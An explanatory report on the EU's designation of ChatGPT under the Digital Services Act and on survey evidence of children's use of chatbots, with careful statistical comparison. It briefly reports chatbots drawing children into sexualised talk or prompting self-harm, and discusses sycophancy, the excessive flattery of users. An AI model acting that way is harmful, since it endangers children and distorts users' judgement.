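# Children's use of AI chatbots and the EU's designation of ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

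## What the Commission decided, and where children come into it

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission placed ChatGPT, an AI chatbot run by the US company OpenAI, in the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that sets duties for online intermediaries. ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot in that tier. The decision obliges OpenAI to assess and reduce several kinds of risk from the service, including negative effects on minors (anyone under 18).

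The Commission's formal reason for designating ChatGPT was that OpenAI had reported enough users, not that many children were by then using chatbots for schoolwork, advice and company. Risks to children are among those that every service in the tier must then examine.

### The Digital Services Act and its top tier

The DSA entered into force in November 2022. It puts general obligations on online platforms and search engines, and a second, stricter set on those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, roughly one in ten of the population (Hajdari, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, Euronews). To apply the stricter set, the Commission designates a service under one of two categories, and the service then has four months to comply.

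A very large online platform (VLOP) stores what its users contribute and spreads it to the public. Reddit and Roblox, which the Commission designated on the same day as ChatGPT, both fit this description because people post to Reddit's discussion communities and Roblox users build games for other users to play. The equivalent category for search is the very large online search engine (VLOSE). The Commission made its first designations in April 2023, naming 17 platforms and two search engines (Lacourt, *DSA*, 2023). Those two, Google Search and Microsoft's Bing, were the only services in the search category until ChatGPT joined them, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). The three new designations brought the total across both categories to 28 services.

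A company in this tier must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of its service, undergo yearly independent audits and give vetted researchers access to data. The Commission supervises it together with a national regulator, which for ChatGPT is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán because OpenAI has its EU establishment there. Fines can reach 6% of annual worldwide turnover. Serious and repeated violations can lead to a ban on operating in Europe, according to a report by the news agency AFP in The Standard.

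Designation is not a finding of wrongdoing, and penalties have come slowly. PPC Land reports that the shopping site Temu was designated in May 2024 and fined €200 million two years later. By the day of ChatGPT's designation, the Commission had fined three companies under the DSA. It fined Temu and AliExpress over illegal products, and the social network X over its advertising repository and other breaches. None of these fines gives much indication of how the Commission would punish a failure to protect minors.

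### Why a chatbot counts as a search engine

The European Commission's full press release, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (IP/26/1772), explains the choice of category in two sentences. It describes ChatGPT as an AI system that responds to users' prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and concludes that this makes ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as an online search engine.

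The reasoning follows from how ChatGPT has changed. At first it answered only from its language model's training, which made it unreliable on current events. OpenAI then built in web search, which users no longer have to switch on. *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) describes how the system determines when a question calls for the live web and returns an answer with links to its sources. OpenAI did not contest the label.

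ChatGPT was already treated as a search engine before the August decision moved it to a higher tier. Article 3(j) of the DSA defines a search engine as a service whose users can, at least in principle, search the whole web. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) recall that as early as 2023 they used this definition to argue for designating ChatGPT. They add that since 2024 both the Commission and OpenAI, in its own transparency reports, have treated ChatGPT as subject to the general obligations for search engines.

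"We believe that ChatGPT is like a search engine", a Commission source told Stieffatre early in 2026 (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’*). The source added that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot inside a social network, as Grok is inside X. The Commission had already used X's designation to open an investigation into Grok in January 2026, but ChatGPT is the first chatbot to be designated in its own right.

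### From 11 million users to 159 million

Search engines must publish their average number of monthly users in the EU at least once every six months. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, this figure helps determine whether a service qualifies as very large. OpenAI publishes its count on a help page titled *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. The count covers only ChatGPT search, the part of the product that looks things up online.

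ChatGPT search's average monthly user count in the EU was just under the threshold for designation in the six months to March 2025, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* reported. The next figure, which OpenAI published on 22 October 2025, was far above it. Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms* still called designation hypothetical, on the ground that ChatGPT was not strictly a search tool.

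| Period | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| As of 31 October 2024 | 11.2 million | The Decoder |
| Six months to March 2025 | 41.3 million | The Decoder |
| Six months to September 2025 | 120.4 million | Agence Europe |
| Six months to March 2026 | 159.1 million | PPC Land |
| Six months to September 2026 | 185.6 million | OpenAI |

The decision came ten months after the 120.4 million figure. The Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said that its services were assessing the numbers and that large language models might fall under the DSA, but only after analysis on a "case-by-case basis" (The News, *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act*). On 2 February 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told members of the European Parliament in writing that the Commission aimed to finish in the first quarter of the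 year, but it missed that target. It was still assessing the matter in late April, when OpenAI published the figure of about 159 million (Brandstätter, 2026, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*). By 30 July the Commission planned to designate ChatGPT as soon as August (Stan, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox set for the EU’s strictest platform rules*).

Throughout those months, it was publicly unclear what kind of service ChatGPT is in law, though there was little doubt about its size.

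The figure of 159.1 million comes from OpenAI, and PPC Land points out that the Commission publishes such figures without endorsing the method behind them. This matters little legally, since OpenAI would have had to overstate its users more than threefold for the true number to fall below 45 million. The figure is much less useful for understanding children's use. It counts users of ChatGPT's search, whom Vermeulen and Lemoine call "only a slice" of its EU user base, because the ordinary chat does not necessarily search the web. OpenAI's page also gives no breakdown by age, so it doesn't show how many of those users are minors.

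The Commission set all three services a deadline of four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". Several outlets, including Euronews and The Next Web (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*), wrote "end of November", which would be three months. The error may have started with the official text, because MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026), a summary of the Commission's statement from the same morning, also gives the November date. *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*, a Financial Times report in The Irish Times, gives the end of December, which fits the Commission's wording, and quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company was preparing to comply. The four months were still running in early December 2026.

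### What the announcement has on children

The European Commission's announcement mentions minors only in its list of risks that the three services must assess and reduce. The notice on the Commission's website lists "negative effects on minors" alongside harm to users' mental and physical wellbeing, the spread of illegal content, and risks to elections, public security and fundamental rights. The full press release repeats the list and contains nothing else about children. Virkkunen's statement in the release refers to the services' "large impact on our citizens and society".

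The line on minors is part of a list taken from the law, and the same wording applies to a discussion forum and a games platform, so it is not a finding about ChatGPT. Lacourt's account of the first designations, more than three years earlier, already gives the protection of users, "including minors", as an aim of the regulation.

The other services on the list show that designation depends on having at least 45 million users. Roblox is popular with children, but it was designated because it had 46.6 million users, and with two million fewer it would not have been. A service can also lose its designation when its audience falls below the threshold, even if its content is no more suitable for children. PPC Land cites the adult site Stripchat, whose designation the Commission ended in May 2025; the additional duties lapsed four months later.

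Whatever triggered the duty, from January OpenAI must examine risks to minors and act on them, and the Commission gains powers to investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and, "where applicable, any related system". How far that extends to conversations in which ChatGPT never searches the web is disputed.

Most news reports repeated the Commission's list without elaborating. Euronews listed the protection of minors among the subjects of the yearly risk assessments, AFP quoted the line on negative effects, and the Financial Times mentioned a duty to protect minors' privacy and security. The Straits Times, a Singapore newspaper, gave the subject more attention. *EU landmark rules for ChatGPT give Singapore the blueprint* (Chee, 2026), published on 6 September, presented the European rules largely as child protection: age checks against pornography and gambling, changes to the way systems recommend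 content to children, and accounts that are private by default so that strangers cannot make contact. Dirk Hartung, a law professor in Singapore, told the paper that companies would struggle to argue that they could not offer the same protection in Singapore.

Those measures mostly address problems on social networks and video sites. A private account, for example, keeps strangers away from a child but doesn't make the child's conversations with a chatbot any safer.

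### Assistants and companions

Research on that kind of conversation had appeared in the months before the decision. In May 2026 the European Parliamentary Research Service's *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate* (2026) warned of cases in which chatbots had drawn children into sexualised conversations or prompted them to harm themselves. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, published a policy brief, *When AI becomes a friend* (2026), in June. On 3 August Australia's online safety regulator released a survey of almost 2,000 children aged 10 to 17, in which 78% had used an AI assistant, most commonly ChatGPT, according to MLex's *Australian children turn to AI for personal, social reasons, report shows* (2026). Over 70% of American teenagers surveyed by Common Sense Media, a US organisation that studies children and media, had tried AI companions, according to Digital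 Watch's *Teens turn to AI for advice and friendship*.

*Talking to machines*, the Australian eSafety Commissioner's survey report, distinguishes AI assistants from AI companions by how companies present them. Companies present assistants, such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, as tools for performing tasks, finding information and learning. They present companions, such as Character.AI, as offering connection, friendship or emotional support, and often design them to feel personal.

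Assistants and companions are marketed and designed differently, but a child can tell either one about a quarrel at home just as easily. The regulator notes that the boundary is blurring, since both types now offer features such as memory and personalisation. More than half of the surveyed children who had used either type had done so for personal or social reasons, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *From homework to heartache*.

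In August the Commission designated only ChatGPT, the first AI chatbot in the tier. No dedicated companion app was in the tier that day, and under the 45 million rule an app with a small but very young audience can stay out indefinitely. The Commission addressed companionship separately on 17 September, when it presented the EU KIDS Act, a proposed law that covers AI chatbots and companions by name, as Galissaire (2026) describes in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*. Virkkunen said then that chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, a step meant to lower the risk of emotional dependence, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. Her statement on ChatGPT's designation seventeen days earlier did not mention chatbots acting as friends or the risk of emotional dependence.

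## How many children use chatbots, and how the surveys found out

OpenAI's count of its European users has no breakdown by age, so the evidence on how many children use chatbots comes mainly from surveys of children. The best-known figures, from Australia's eSafety Commissioner, UNICEF and Common Sense Media, are hard to compare because the three organisations surveyed different age groups, found the children in different ways and counted different things as using AI. None of the surveys covers a country in the EU.

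### Australia: children reached through their parents

The eSafety Commissioner surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 online between 2 February and 4 March 2026. Octopus Group, a panel company, recruited them through parents who had signed up for invitations to online research. Each parent took part with only one child. The parent gave consent and the child agreed to take part. The questionnaire took between 5 and 13 minutes. The regulator set quotas for age, gender, state, type of location, local prosperity, Indigenous identity and language spoken at home, then weighted the answers to correct the small remaining mismatches.

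The sample closely matches Australia's children on those characteristics. But it is a non-probability sample, meaning the researchers did not draw children at random from the whole population. Weighting cannot correct for traits that nobody measured. For instance, families who join survey panels may be more comfortable with new technology than other families.

Children picked the tools they had used from a list and could add others. The researchers sorted the tools into assistants and companions based on their marketing. They left out tools with a single function, such as the image generator DALL-E, and home assistants such as Alexa and Siri.

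By this count, only 8% of the children had ever used a companion, while 78% had used an assistant. ChatGPT was by far the most widely used chatbot, at 70%. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot were at 20% each, and Meta AI was at 14%. Character.AI, the most popular companion, had been used by 5%.

The "ever used" figures include children who tried a chatbot once and lost interest. The regulator's figures for use in the previous four weeks were 65% for assistants, 56% for ChatGPT and 4% for companions. Most children who had tried ChatGPT had therefore used it in that period, while about half of those who had tried a companion had not.

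Assistant use rises from 64% of children aged 10 to 12 to 86% of those aged 13 to 15, then levels off at 89% among older teenagers. Companion use varies less with age (6%, 10% and 9%) than with children's circumstances. Companions had been used by 17% of children with a diagnosed mental health condition. They had also been used by 27% of teenagers the regulator calls "sexually diverse", compared with 8% of heterosexual teenagers. The "sexually diverse" group includes teenagers of any sexuality other than heterosexual and those still working out their sexuality. One child in twenty had used an assistant or companion whose terms restrict it to adults.

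These figures depend on what children chose to report in a survey that reached them through a parent, and the regulator warns that some may have kept quiet about companions for that reason. It also asked the parents which tools their child had used. Among parents whose child had used an assistant, 85% knew about it, compared with only 43% of parents whose child had used a companion. A child whose parents don't know about an app has a reason not to report it, so the 8% figure may well be too low.

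The survey also ended five days before Australia's new rules on age-restricted material took effect for AI services on 9 March 2026.

### From a share of users to a share of children

Most of the later questions in the Australian survey went only to the 1,539 children who had used an assistant or a companion. Percentages from those questions are shares of users, and the corresponding shares of all children would be lower.

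Take frequency. Of the 1,539 users, 20% used these tools at least once a day, 28% a few times a week and 44% once a week or less, while 7% had stopped. To turn the first figure into a share of all children, multiply it by the proportion of children who are users:

1,539 ÷ 1,950 = 0.79, and 0.79 × 20% = 15.8%

The eSafety Commissioner's figure for daily chatbot use is 16% of all children. The 20% of users who had a potentially harmful interaction also make up about 16% of all the children surveyed.

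The correction is small in Australia because most children there use AI. The gap between the two kinds of percentage is much wider where fewer children do, as in UNICEF's data.

### What a margin of error covers

Small groups raise another difficulty. When researchers draw a random sample, the share they find will differ somewhat from the true one by chance. The usual measure of this is the 95% margin of error, which for a share *p* among *n* people is

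1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

About 95 in 100 samples of the same size would give a result within the margin of error of the true figure. Of 1,539 users, 20% had had a potentially harmful interaction, with a margin of 2 percentage points, or a range of 18% to 22%.

Among sexually diverse teenagers, the corresponding share was 31%, or about 27 of only 86 who had used a chatbot. The formula gives a margin of almost 10 points, for a range of roughly 21% to 41%. Among the 811 straight teenagers who had used a chatbot, 16% reported such an interaction, with a margin of 2.5 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap between the groups, but the gap has a margin of about 10 points, so the true difference could be as small as 5 points or as large as 25.

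Even these margins understate the uncertainty, because the formula assumes that participants were chosen at random. In the Australian survey, children took part only if their parents had joined a panel, accepted an invitation and let them answer. If these families differ from others in how their children use chatbots, the result will be off by an amount that the formula doesn't measure. Surveying ten times as many children from the same panels would shrink the margin to about a third of its size but wouldn't reduce this error.

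The margins are still useful as a minimum test. A difference deserves some attention only if it falls well outside them and there is no obvious reason why panel families would produce it. The eSafety Commissioner follows a similar rule, reporting differences between groups only if they are statistically significant and comparing only groups of at least 50.

### The ten countries behind UNICEF's 20 million

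UNICEF's figures have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The sampling is better, but the data are older and the question was broader.

UNICEF's *Children are adopting AI technologies more than three times faster than adults* (2026), a statement of 30 June, estimates that at least 20 million children have used AI in ten countries: Armenia, Brazil, Colombia, the Dominican Republic, Jordan, Mexico, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Pakistan and Serbia. None of these countries is in the EU.

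UNICEF's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (2026), the research brief behind the statement, draws on the second phase of Disrupting Harm. UNICEF leads this project with Interpol and ECPAT International, a network that works against the sexual exploitation of children. In each country, UNICEF and the polling company Ipsos surveyed about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 and 1,000 of their parents or caregivers. The household surveys were designed to represent the whole country, and they avoid the self-selection of an online panel. They ended in early 2025, more than a year before UNICEF published the figures.

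The children said whether they had ever used AI, and the question gave ChatGPT, Snapchat's My AI, Bing Chat, Stable Diffusion, DALL-E and Midjourney as examples. The last three make images, so a child who had only ever generated a picture counts as a user, even without having used a chatbot. Children could also answer "I don't know what artificial intelligence is", and a substantial number did in the countries with the fewest users. Some of them may have used AI without recognising it under that name.

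An average of 38% of the children across the ten countries had used AI, with national figures ranging from 18% to 50%. More older teenagers had used it than younger ones (44% against 33%). UNICEF calculated the 20 million figure by combining the national shares with United Nations population figures for 2024 and estimates of how many children in each country use the internet.

The claim that children are adopting AI "more than three times faster" than adults comes from comparing the 38% of children who had used AI with the 12% of parents and caregivers who had. The research brief accurately describes children as over three times more likely to be users, but the statement presents this as a difference in speed. "Faster" is arguably correct as an average over the period since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, because hardly anyone in either group can have used such tools before then. But one round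 of surveys cannot show how quickly use is growing in either group now, or whether parents are catching up.

The ratio also doesn't hold everywhere. In the Australian survey, 87% of the parents had used an AI assistant, compared with 78% of the children. Those parents belonged to online panels, so they probably use more technology than most adults, but the contrast is too large to ignore. A generation gap in Pakistan or Jordan in early 2025 is poor evidence of one in France or Germany in late 2026.

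UNICEF said in its statement that more than 2 million children, "or 1 in 10", turn to AI for advice about their worries. But the figure in the brief is 11% of the children who use AI, which is roughly 4% of all the internet-using children surveyed.

### The American survey of AI companions

The highest figure for AI companion use comes from the United States. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a report for Common Sense Media, found that 72% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month, and 13% used one daily.

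NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, questioned 1,060 teenagers between 30 April and 14 May 2025. Of these, 719 came from a panel NORC had recruited by drawing US households at random. The other 341 came from a commercial panel that people choose to join, and NORC adjusted their answers statistically to bring them closer to the population. The published margin of error is 4.2 percentage points, compared with about 3 under the simple formula for a sample this size, because it allows for the precision lost through the survey's design.

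The randomly selected part of the sample still depended on who agreed to answer, and its cumulative response rate was 10.3% after refusals and dropouts at every stage. Even so, this is a stronger sample than the Australian one, and a sampling error of 4 points is far too small to explain a gap between 72% and 8%.

The definition that the teenagers read before answering explains most of this. It described AI companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", designed for conversations that feel personal and meaningful. Its examples of use were chatting about one's day, talking through feelings, creating a character and role-playing. It named Character.AI and Replika, and said that ChatGPT or Claude could also count when someone used them as companions. It excluded homework helpers and voice assistants that only answer questions.

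Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) explained this broad definition. Common Sense Media's press release, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), left it out of the headline, so a reader who saw only the headline could easily think that three-quarters of American teenagers use apps like Replika.

### Why one survey found 72% and the other 8%

Robb and Mann's American survey defined companion use by how teenagers used any chatbot, while the eSafety Commissioner's Australian survey defined it by which products children used. A girl who tells ChatGPT about a falling-out with a friend could therefore count as a companion user in the American survey, but would count as an assistant user in the Australian one.

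The Australian data allow an estimate of how much it matters whether a survey counts by product or by use. The sample included 1,196 teenagers aged 13 to 17, the same ages as in the American survey. About 10% of them had used a product marketed as a companion. The regulator also asked whether children had used either type of chatbot for personal reasons, such as seeking advice, talking about feelings or just hanging out. Among those who had used a chatbot, 54% of the younger teenagers and 58% of the older ones had used one for such reasons. That is about 580 teenagers, or 49% of all the teenagers surveyed.

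Personal use in the Australian survey includes advice about physical health, which many people would not call companionship, so it matches the American definition only loosely. Still, the calculation closes well over half of the gap.

Part of the rest probably comes from confusion among the American teenagers. Robb and Mann acknowledge that some may have counted ordinary use, such as getting help from ChatGPT with homework, despite the instructions, which could have inflated the result. Answers to another question support this explanation. Asked how they used or viewed AI companions, 46% of all the teenagers chose "as a tool or program", and only 33% chose any of the social purposes on offer, from practising conversation to friendship and romance. Counting only social uses would lower the American figure for companion use from 72% to 33%.

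Any underreporting in Australia would mean the real gap is smaller still. Differences between the two countries may also play a part, but no survey has used the same question with children in both, so the size of those differences is unknown. The surveys' dates don't help to explain the gap, because the American survey came about nine months earlier and chatbot use was growing.

Both figures are correct, and they suit different purposes. The 8% is the better estimate of how many children a rule on companion apps would affect, but a poor estimate of how many have personal conversations with a chatbot. Of the roughly 830 Australian children who had used a chatbot for personal reasons, only 77 had used a companion in that way. A law that defines companions by their marketing would not cover most of these conversations.

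### The 2026 successor

Common Sense Media's closest follow-up to its survey of companions is *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), intended as the first in a series. For it, the polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 between 18 and 26 March 2026. The introduction that the children read divided AI into chatbots, summaries in search results, image and video generators, learning tools and writing assistants. Companions were not a separate category, so the new figures do not show whether the 72% has gone up or down.

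They do give a better picture of chatbot use in general. Two-thirds of the children (67%) had used a chatbot, ranging from 58% of those aged 9 to 12 to 77% of those aged 16 and 17. Use of any kind of AI was much higher, at 86%, mainly because 75% had come across AI summaries in a search engine, which children can see without choosing to use AI. Daily use of any AI was 24%, which isn't comparable with Australia's 16% because that figure covers only chatbots.

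Two surveys of American teenagers, taken at about the same time, gave different figures. The Pew Research Center reported in February 2026 that 64% of those aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots. Common Sense Media found 71% among those aged 13 to 15 and 77% among those aged 16 and 17, which is about ten points higher than Pew's figure across the full age range.

### The evidence from Europe

The best source for the countries where ChatGPT's designation applies is EU Kids Online, a network of researchers who study children's internet use across Europe. *European children's use and understanding of Generative AI* (Staksrud, Mascheroni and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of 25,592 children aged 9 to 16 in 17 countries and on interviews with 244 teenagers. The survey and interviews together covered 20 countries, according to the London School of Economics announcement, *New report underlines how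 AI is already a major part of childhood* (2026). These include Germany, Ireland, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Spain, but also Switzerland and the United Kingdom, so the results do not describe the EU alone.

Around seven in ten European children reported using some form of generative AI, according to UNICEF's summary of the project's findings, with a range from 40% to 100%. That includes AI built into other services and stand-alone tools like Gemini, so the share using chatbots is at most seven in ten and could be a good deal lower. In the American survey of 2026, use of any AI was 19 percentage points higher than use of chatbots.

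EU Kids Online has since published a broader study of children's lives online. It surveyed 28,465 children aged 10 to 16 in 19 countries between April 2025 and April 2026, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. The report on generative AI may cover fewer countries because it came out in February 2026, before that survey had ended.

Common Sense Media has also studied families in the EU, separately from its American surveys. The Lisbon Council's *Youth Self-Report vs Parental Estimates of AI Use* (2026) presents some of the results for young people aged 12 to 17. Their most common use of AI was searching for information, at 56%, though only 39% of parents thought their children used it for this. By contrast, 47% of parents believed their children made images and videos with AI, but only 27% of the young people reported doing so. Surveys that ask parents about children's use would evidently produce different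 results from surveys that ask the children.

The most recent figures come from the UK, outside the EU. *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published by the British communications regulator Ofcom on 24 November, reports on a survey from August and September. Ofcom questioned 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents, according to *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), an article by the online safety education group Children of the Digital Age. Of the children who use the internet, 81% had used a chatbot in the previous six months.

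| Survey | Children | Fieldwork | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNICEF | Internet users aged 12–17, ten non-EU countries | Ended early 2025 | Any AI, ever | 38% |
| Robb and Mann | Aged 13–17, US | April–May 2025 | Any chatbot used as a companion, ever | 72% |
| eSafety Commissioner | Aged 10–17, Australia | February–March 2026 | Assistants, ever | 78% |
| eSafety Commissioner | Aged 10–17, Australia | February–March 2026 | Products marketed as companions, ever | 8% |
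| Common Sense Media | Aged 9–17, US | March 2026 | Chatbots, ever | 67% |
| Staksrud and colleagues | Aged 9–16, 17 European countries | Published February 2026 | Any generative AI | About 70% |
| Ofcom | Internet users aged 8–17, UK | August–September 2026 | Chatbots, past six months | 81% |

It is unclear which children the British 81% describes. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives it as the figure for ages 11 to 17. If that is right, the rate for the full range from 8 to 17 is probably lower, since younger children use chatbots less in every survey that reports them separately.

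Telecompaper also reports that 35% of the British children who use chatbots do so daily. If both figures cover the same ages, about 28% of internet-using children use chatbots daily, compared with 16% of all children in Australia half a year earlier. The surveys differ too much to show how fast daily use is growing. Among British adults, 64% had used a chatbot in the same six months, so British children were about a quarter more likely to have used one. That gap is much smaller than the threefold gap in UNICEF's ten countries.

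## Children who confide in chatbots

Children use chatbots mostly for schoolwork, information and fun, but many also bring personal matters to them. The eSafety Commissioner found that 91% of Australian children who had used a chatbot had used one to find information, learn or translate, and 54% had used one for some personal purpose.

Advice makes up the largest part of this personal use. Among child users, 33% had asked a chatbot what to do in a situation, 33% had asked about their physical health and 20% about their mental health or wellbeing. Children had also talked about their feelings or challenges in their lives (22%), chatted much as they would with a friend (17%) and role-played (12%). Among teenagers, 7% had flirted with a chatbot or treated it as a partner. Many children had done several of these.

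Only some of this is confiding in the ordinary sense. A child who asks about a sprained ankle reveals little more than they would in a search query. Talking about feelings is closer to confiding, and the 22% of users who had done so make up about 17% of all the children surveyed.

The regulator also asked the children why they used chatbots, and 29% gave at least one reason to do with personal support or connection. These included asking about something private or embarrassing (12%), talking without being judged (10%), finding it hard to talk to real people (7%), having nobody else to talk to (6%) and wanting company (5%).

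The gap between the 54% and the 29% suggests that many children don't think of these conversations as seeking support. A boy who asks ChatGPT how to tell his coach he is leaving the team could reasonably call that solving a problem, a motive that 38% of users chose.

### Counts from other countries

Far fewer children report using chatbots for company than for advice. Among British chatbot users aged 8 to 17, 9% had used one for company or as someone to talk to, according to Telecompaper's report on Ofcom's autumn figures. In May, Ofcom (2026) had reported that 11% of children in this age range had used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend". The May figure is a share of all children, not just chatbot users, and covers any AI, so the two figures don't show a decline.

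Internet Matters' *Me Myself AI* (2025), a British report, found that 23% of children who used chatbots had sought advice from them, and 12% said they talked to them because they had no one else to speak with. In the United States, the child protection organisation Thorn found that 31% of minors had used chatbots to talk or get advice about romantic feelings or relationships, according to Education Week (2026). If American teenagers resemble Australian ones, this use is much more common than flirting with the chatbot itself.

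UNICEF estimates that two million children in ten countries ask AI about their worries. They make up about one in ten of the children there who use AI, and in one country the share reached 21%. UNICEF calls its average of 11% similar to the 10% found in a Brazilian study of children who discuss personal problems with generative AI. But the Brazilian figure is a share of all children who use the internet, and on that basis UNICEF's average is about 4%. The brief also cites a figure from the EU, where over 40% of Italians aged 15 to 19 ask AI for help when they are sad or anxious or have important decisions to make. This group includes young adults, and the question covers much more than worries.

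### What children ask of assistants and companions

Almost half of the Australian children who had used ChatGPT (49%) had used it for something personal. Since 70% of all the children had used ChatGPT, this comes to about a third of everyone in the survey:

0.70 × 49% = 34%

The shares were lower for other assistants, including Gemini (34%), Meta AI (28%), Snapchat's My AI (26%) and Copilot (24%). Among children who had used a companion, 45% reported a personal use, which is surprisingly low for products that companies market as friends. The eSafety Commissioner suggests that some children may have been reluctant to admit such uses, or that the questions may have missed some uses.

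Children tend to bring different things to the two types of chatbot:

| Use | Share of assistant users | Share of companion users |
|---|---|---|
| Any personal advice | 46% | 28% |
| Talking about feelings or challenges | 20% | 23% |
| Hanging out or chatting about interests | 15% | 25% |
| Role play | 10% | 25% |
| Flirting or romance (ages 13–17) | 5% | 21% |

The regulator's figures for companion chatbots are based on only 77 children, which implies a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Only 47 answered the question on romance. Chance is unlikely to explain the gaps in advice and role play, but the survey can't show whether children talk about feelings more with one type of chatbot than the other.

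Companion users were more likely to role-play with the chatbot (25%) than assistant users were (10%), but more children role-played with assistants because far more used them (78%, compared with 8% for companions). Multiplying these rates shows that about 8% of all the children had role-played with an assistant and 2% with a companion. By the same calculation, about 16% had talked about their feelings with an assistant and 2% with a companion.

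### From homework to personal talk

Few children start with personal matters. Among those who had discussed personal things with ChatGPT, 9% did so from the first use, 34% after a few uses and 35% after many. The rest were unsure or preferred not to say. The regulator found a similar pattern for the other popular assistants and concluded that practical use becomes more personal as familiarity, "and perhaps trust", builds.

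In a fictional example from Children of the Digital Age, a pupil finishes a maths problem with a chatbot's help, then asks it why a friend has stopped speaking to them, and the conversation moves on to feeling excluded.

The story is plausible, but the timing of first personal conversations is weak evidence for it. Suppose that every conversation had the same one-in-ten chance of turning personal, however well the child knew the chatbot. Then 10% of children would get personal in their first conversation, and about 35% would still not have done so after ten:

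0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

This looks much like the Australian pattern, with no growth in trust. The children also answered from memory, and they were asked how soon they began talking about personal matters, not what they had used ChatGPT for before that. Homework is a reasonable guess because it is such a common use. Following the same children for a year would be a much better test.

The differences between age groups only partly fit the regulator's account. Older teenagers were more likely than children aged 10 to 12 to have asked what to do in a situation (38% against 29%) and to have sought advice about their physical health (38% against 25%) and mental health (24% against 16%). But talking about feelings hardly varied with age, and the youngest children were the most likely to chat with a chatbot for company (21%, against 15% of teenagers).

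The rise with age is steeper among American children. Common Sense Media found that 29% of AI users aged 9 to 12 had discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI, compared with 48% of those aged 16 and 17. The Australian question was similar, so it is unclear why the age pattern differs.

### Memory, personalisation and agreeable replies

Some researchers and regulators suspect that the design of chatbots encourages children to confide in them. Memory lets a chatbot refer to what a child told it last week, and personalisation lets it fit its replies to that child. The eSafety Commissioner argues that because assistants now offer both, teenagers may treat them as social partners regardless of how companies market them, citing a 2026 report by Neugnot-Cerioli on adolescents and human-like AI. Ofcom's discussion paper *Artificial Intimacy* also considers chatbots that seem attentive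 and adapt to earlier conversations, according to Children of the Digital Age.

These are reasonable arguments based on how the products work, but the surveys provide little evidence for them. None compares children whose chatbot remembers them with children whose chatbot does not. The Australian and American surveys didn't list being remembered as a reason for using chatbots, so no child could choose it.

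In the United States, Common Sense Media found that 25% of children who had discussed their feelings with AI sometimes felt that it understood them better than most people do, compared with 3% of other AI users. This might reflect personalisation, since a chatbot that adapts to a child could make the child feel understood. But children who already feel misunderstood may also be more likely to confide in a chatbot.

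There is somewhat more evidence on "sycophancy", researchers' term for excessive validation of a user's views. The Australian regulator cites a 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues as evidence that sycophancy can impair users' judgement and behaviour, even though people may find such replies more satisfying in the short term. In the regulator's own survey, 62% of child users said a chatbot had made them feel reassured or proved right at least some of the time. Either flattery or good advice could explain this result, and the regulator did not try to measure sycophancy.

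The attractions that have the best evidence are simpler ones that teenagers reported themselves. Robb and Mann asked American teenagers who use AI companions to choose up to three reasons for using them. Of these users, 17% chose constant availability, 14% chose the absence of judgement, and 12% chose being able to say things they wouldn't tell friends or family. A chatbot can offer all three without memory or flattery. The most common reasons, though, were entertainment (30%) and curiosity (28%).

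### Who confides most

Children with a diagnosed mental health condition and sexually diverse teenagers, who use companions more than others do, are also more likely to confide in chatbots of either type. The eSafety Commissioner gives these shares of child users:

| Use | No disability | Mental health condition | Straight teenagers | Sexually diverse teenagers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice about mental health | 18% | 39% | 20% | 37% |
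| Talking about feelings or challenges | 20% | 35% | 21% | 37% |
| Hanging out or chatting about interests | 16% | 22% | 13% | 30% |
| Role play | 10% | 18% | 8% | 29% |
| Any personal use | 52% | 63% | 55% | 66% |

Only 126 of the users had a diagnosed mental health condition, so the 39% figure has a margin of error of about 8.5 points. Even so, the gap between 39% and 18% is far too wide to be explained by chance. The smaller gap in chatting for company is much less certain.

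These 126 children are only about one in six of those who had sought advice about mental health. The parents of most of the others reported no diagnosis, so a safeguard limited to children with a known condition would miss most conversations about mental health.

Sexually diverse teenagers differed most from their straight peers in using chatbots for role play, company and romance. Of those who had used a chatbot, 21% had used one for flirting or romance, compared with 5% of straight teenagers. The differences in using chatbots for advice about physical health and everyday situations were within the margin of error for such a small group. The regulator suggests that some of these teenagers may be looking for a connection they can't find offline. It bases this on other research about their social circles, which its own survey did not cover.

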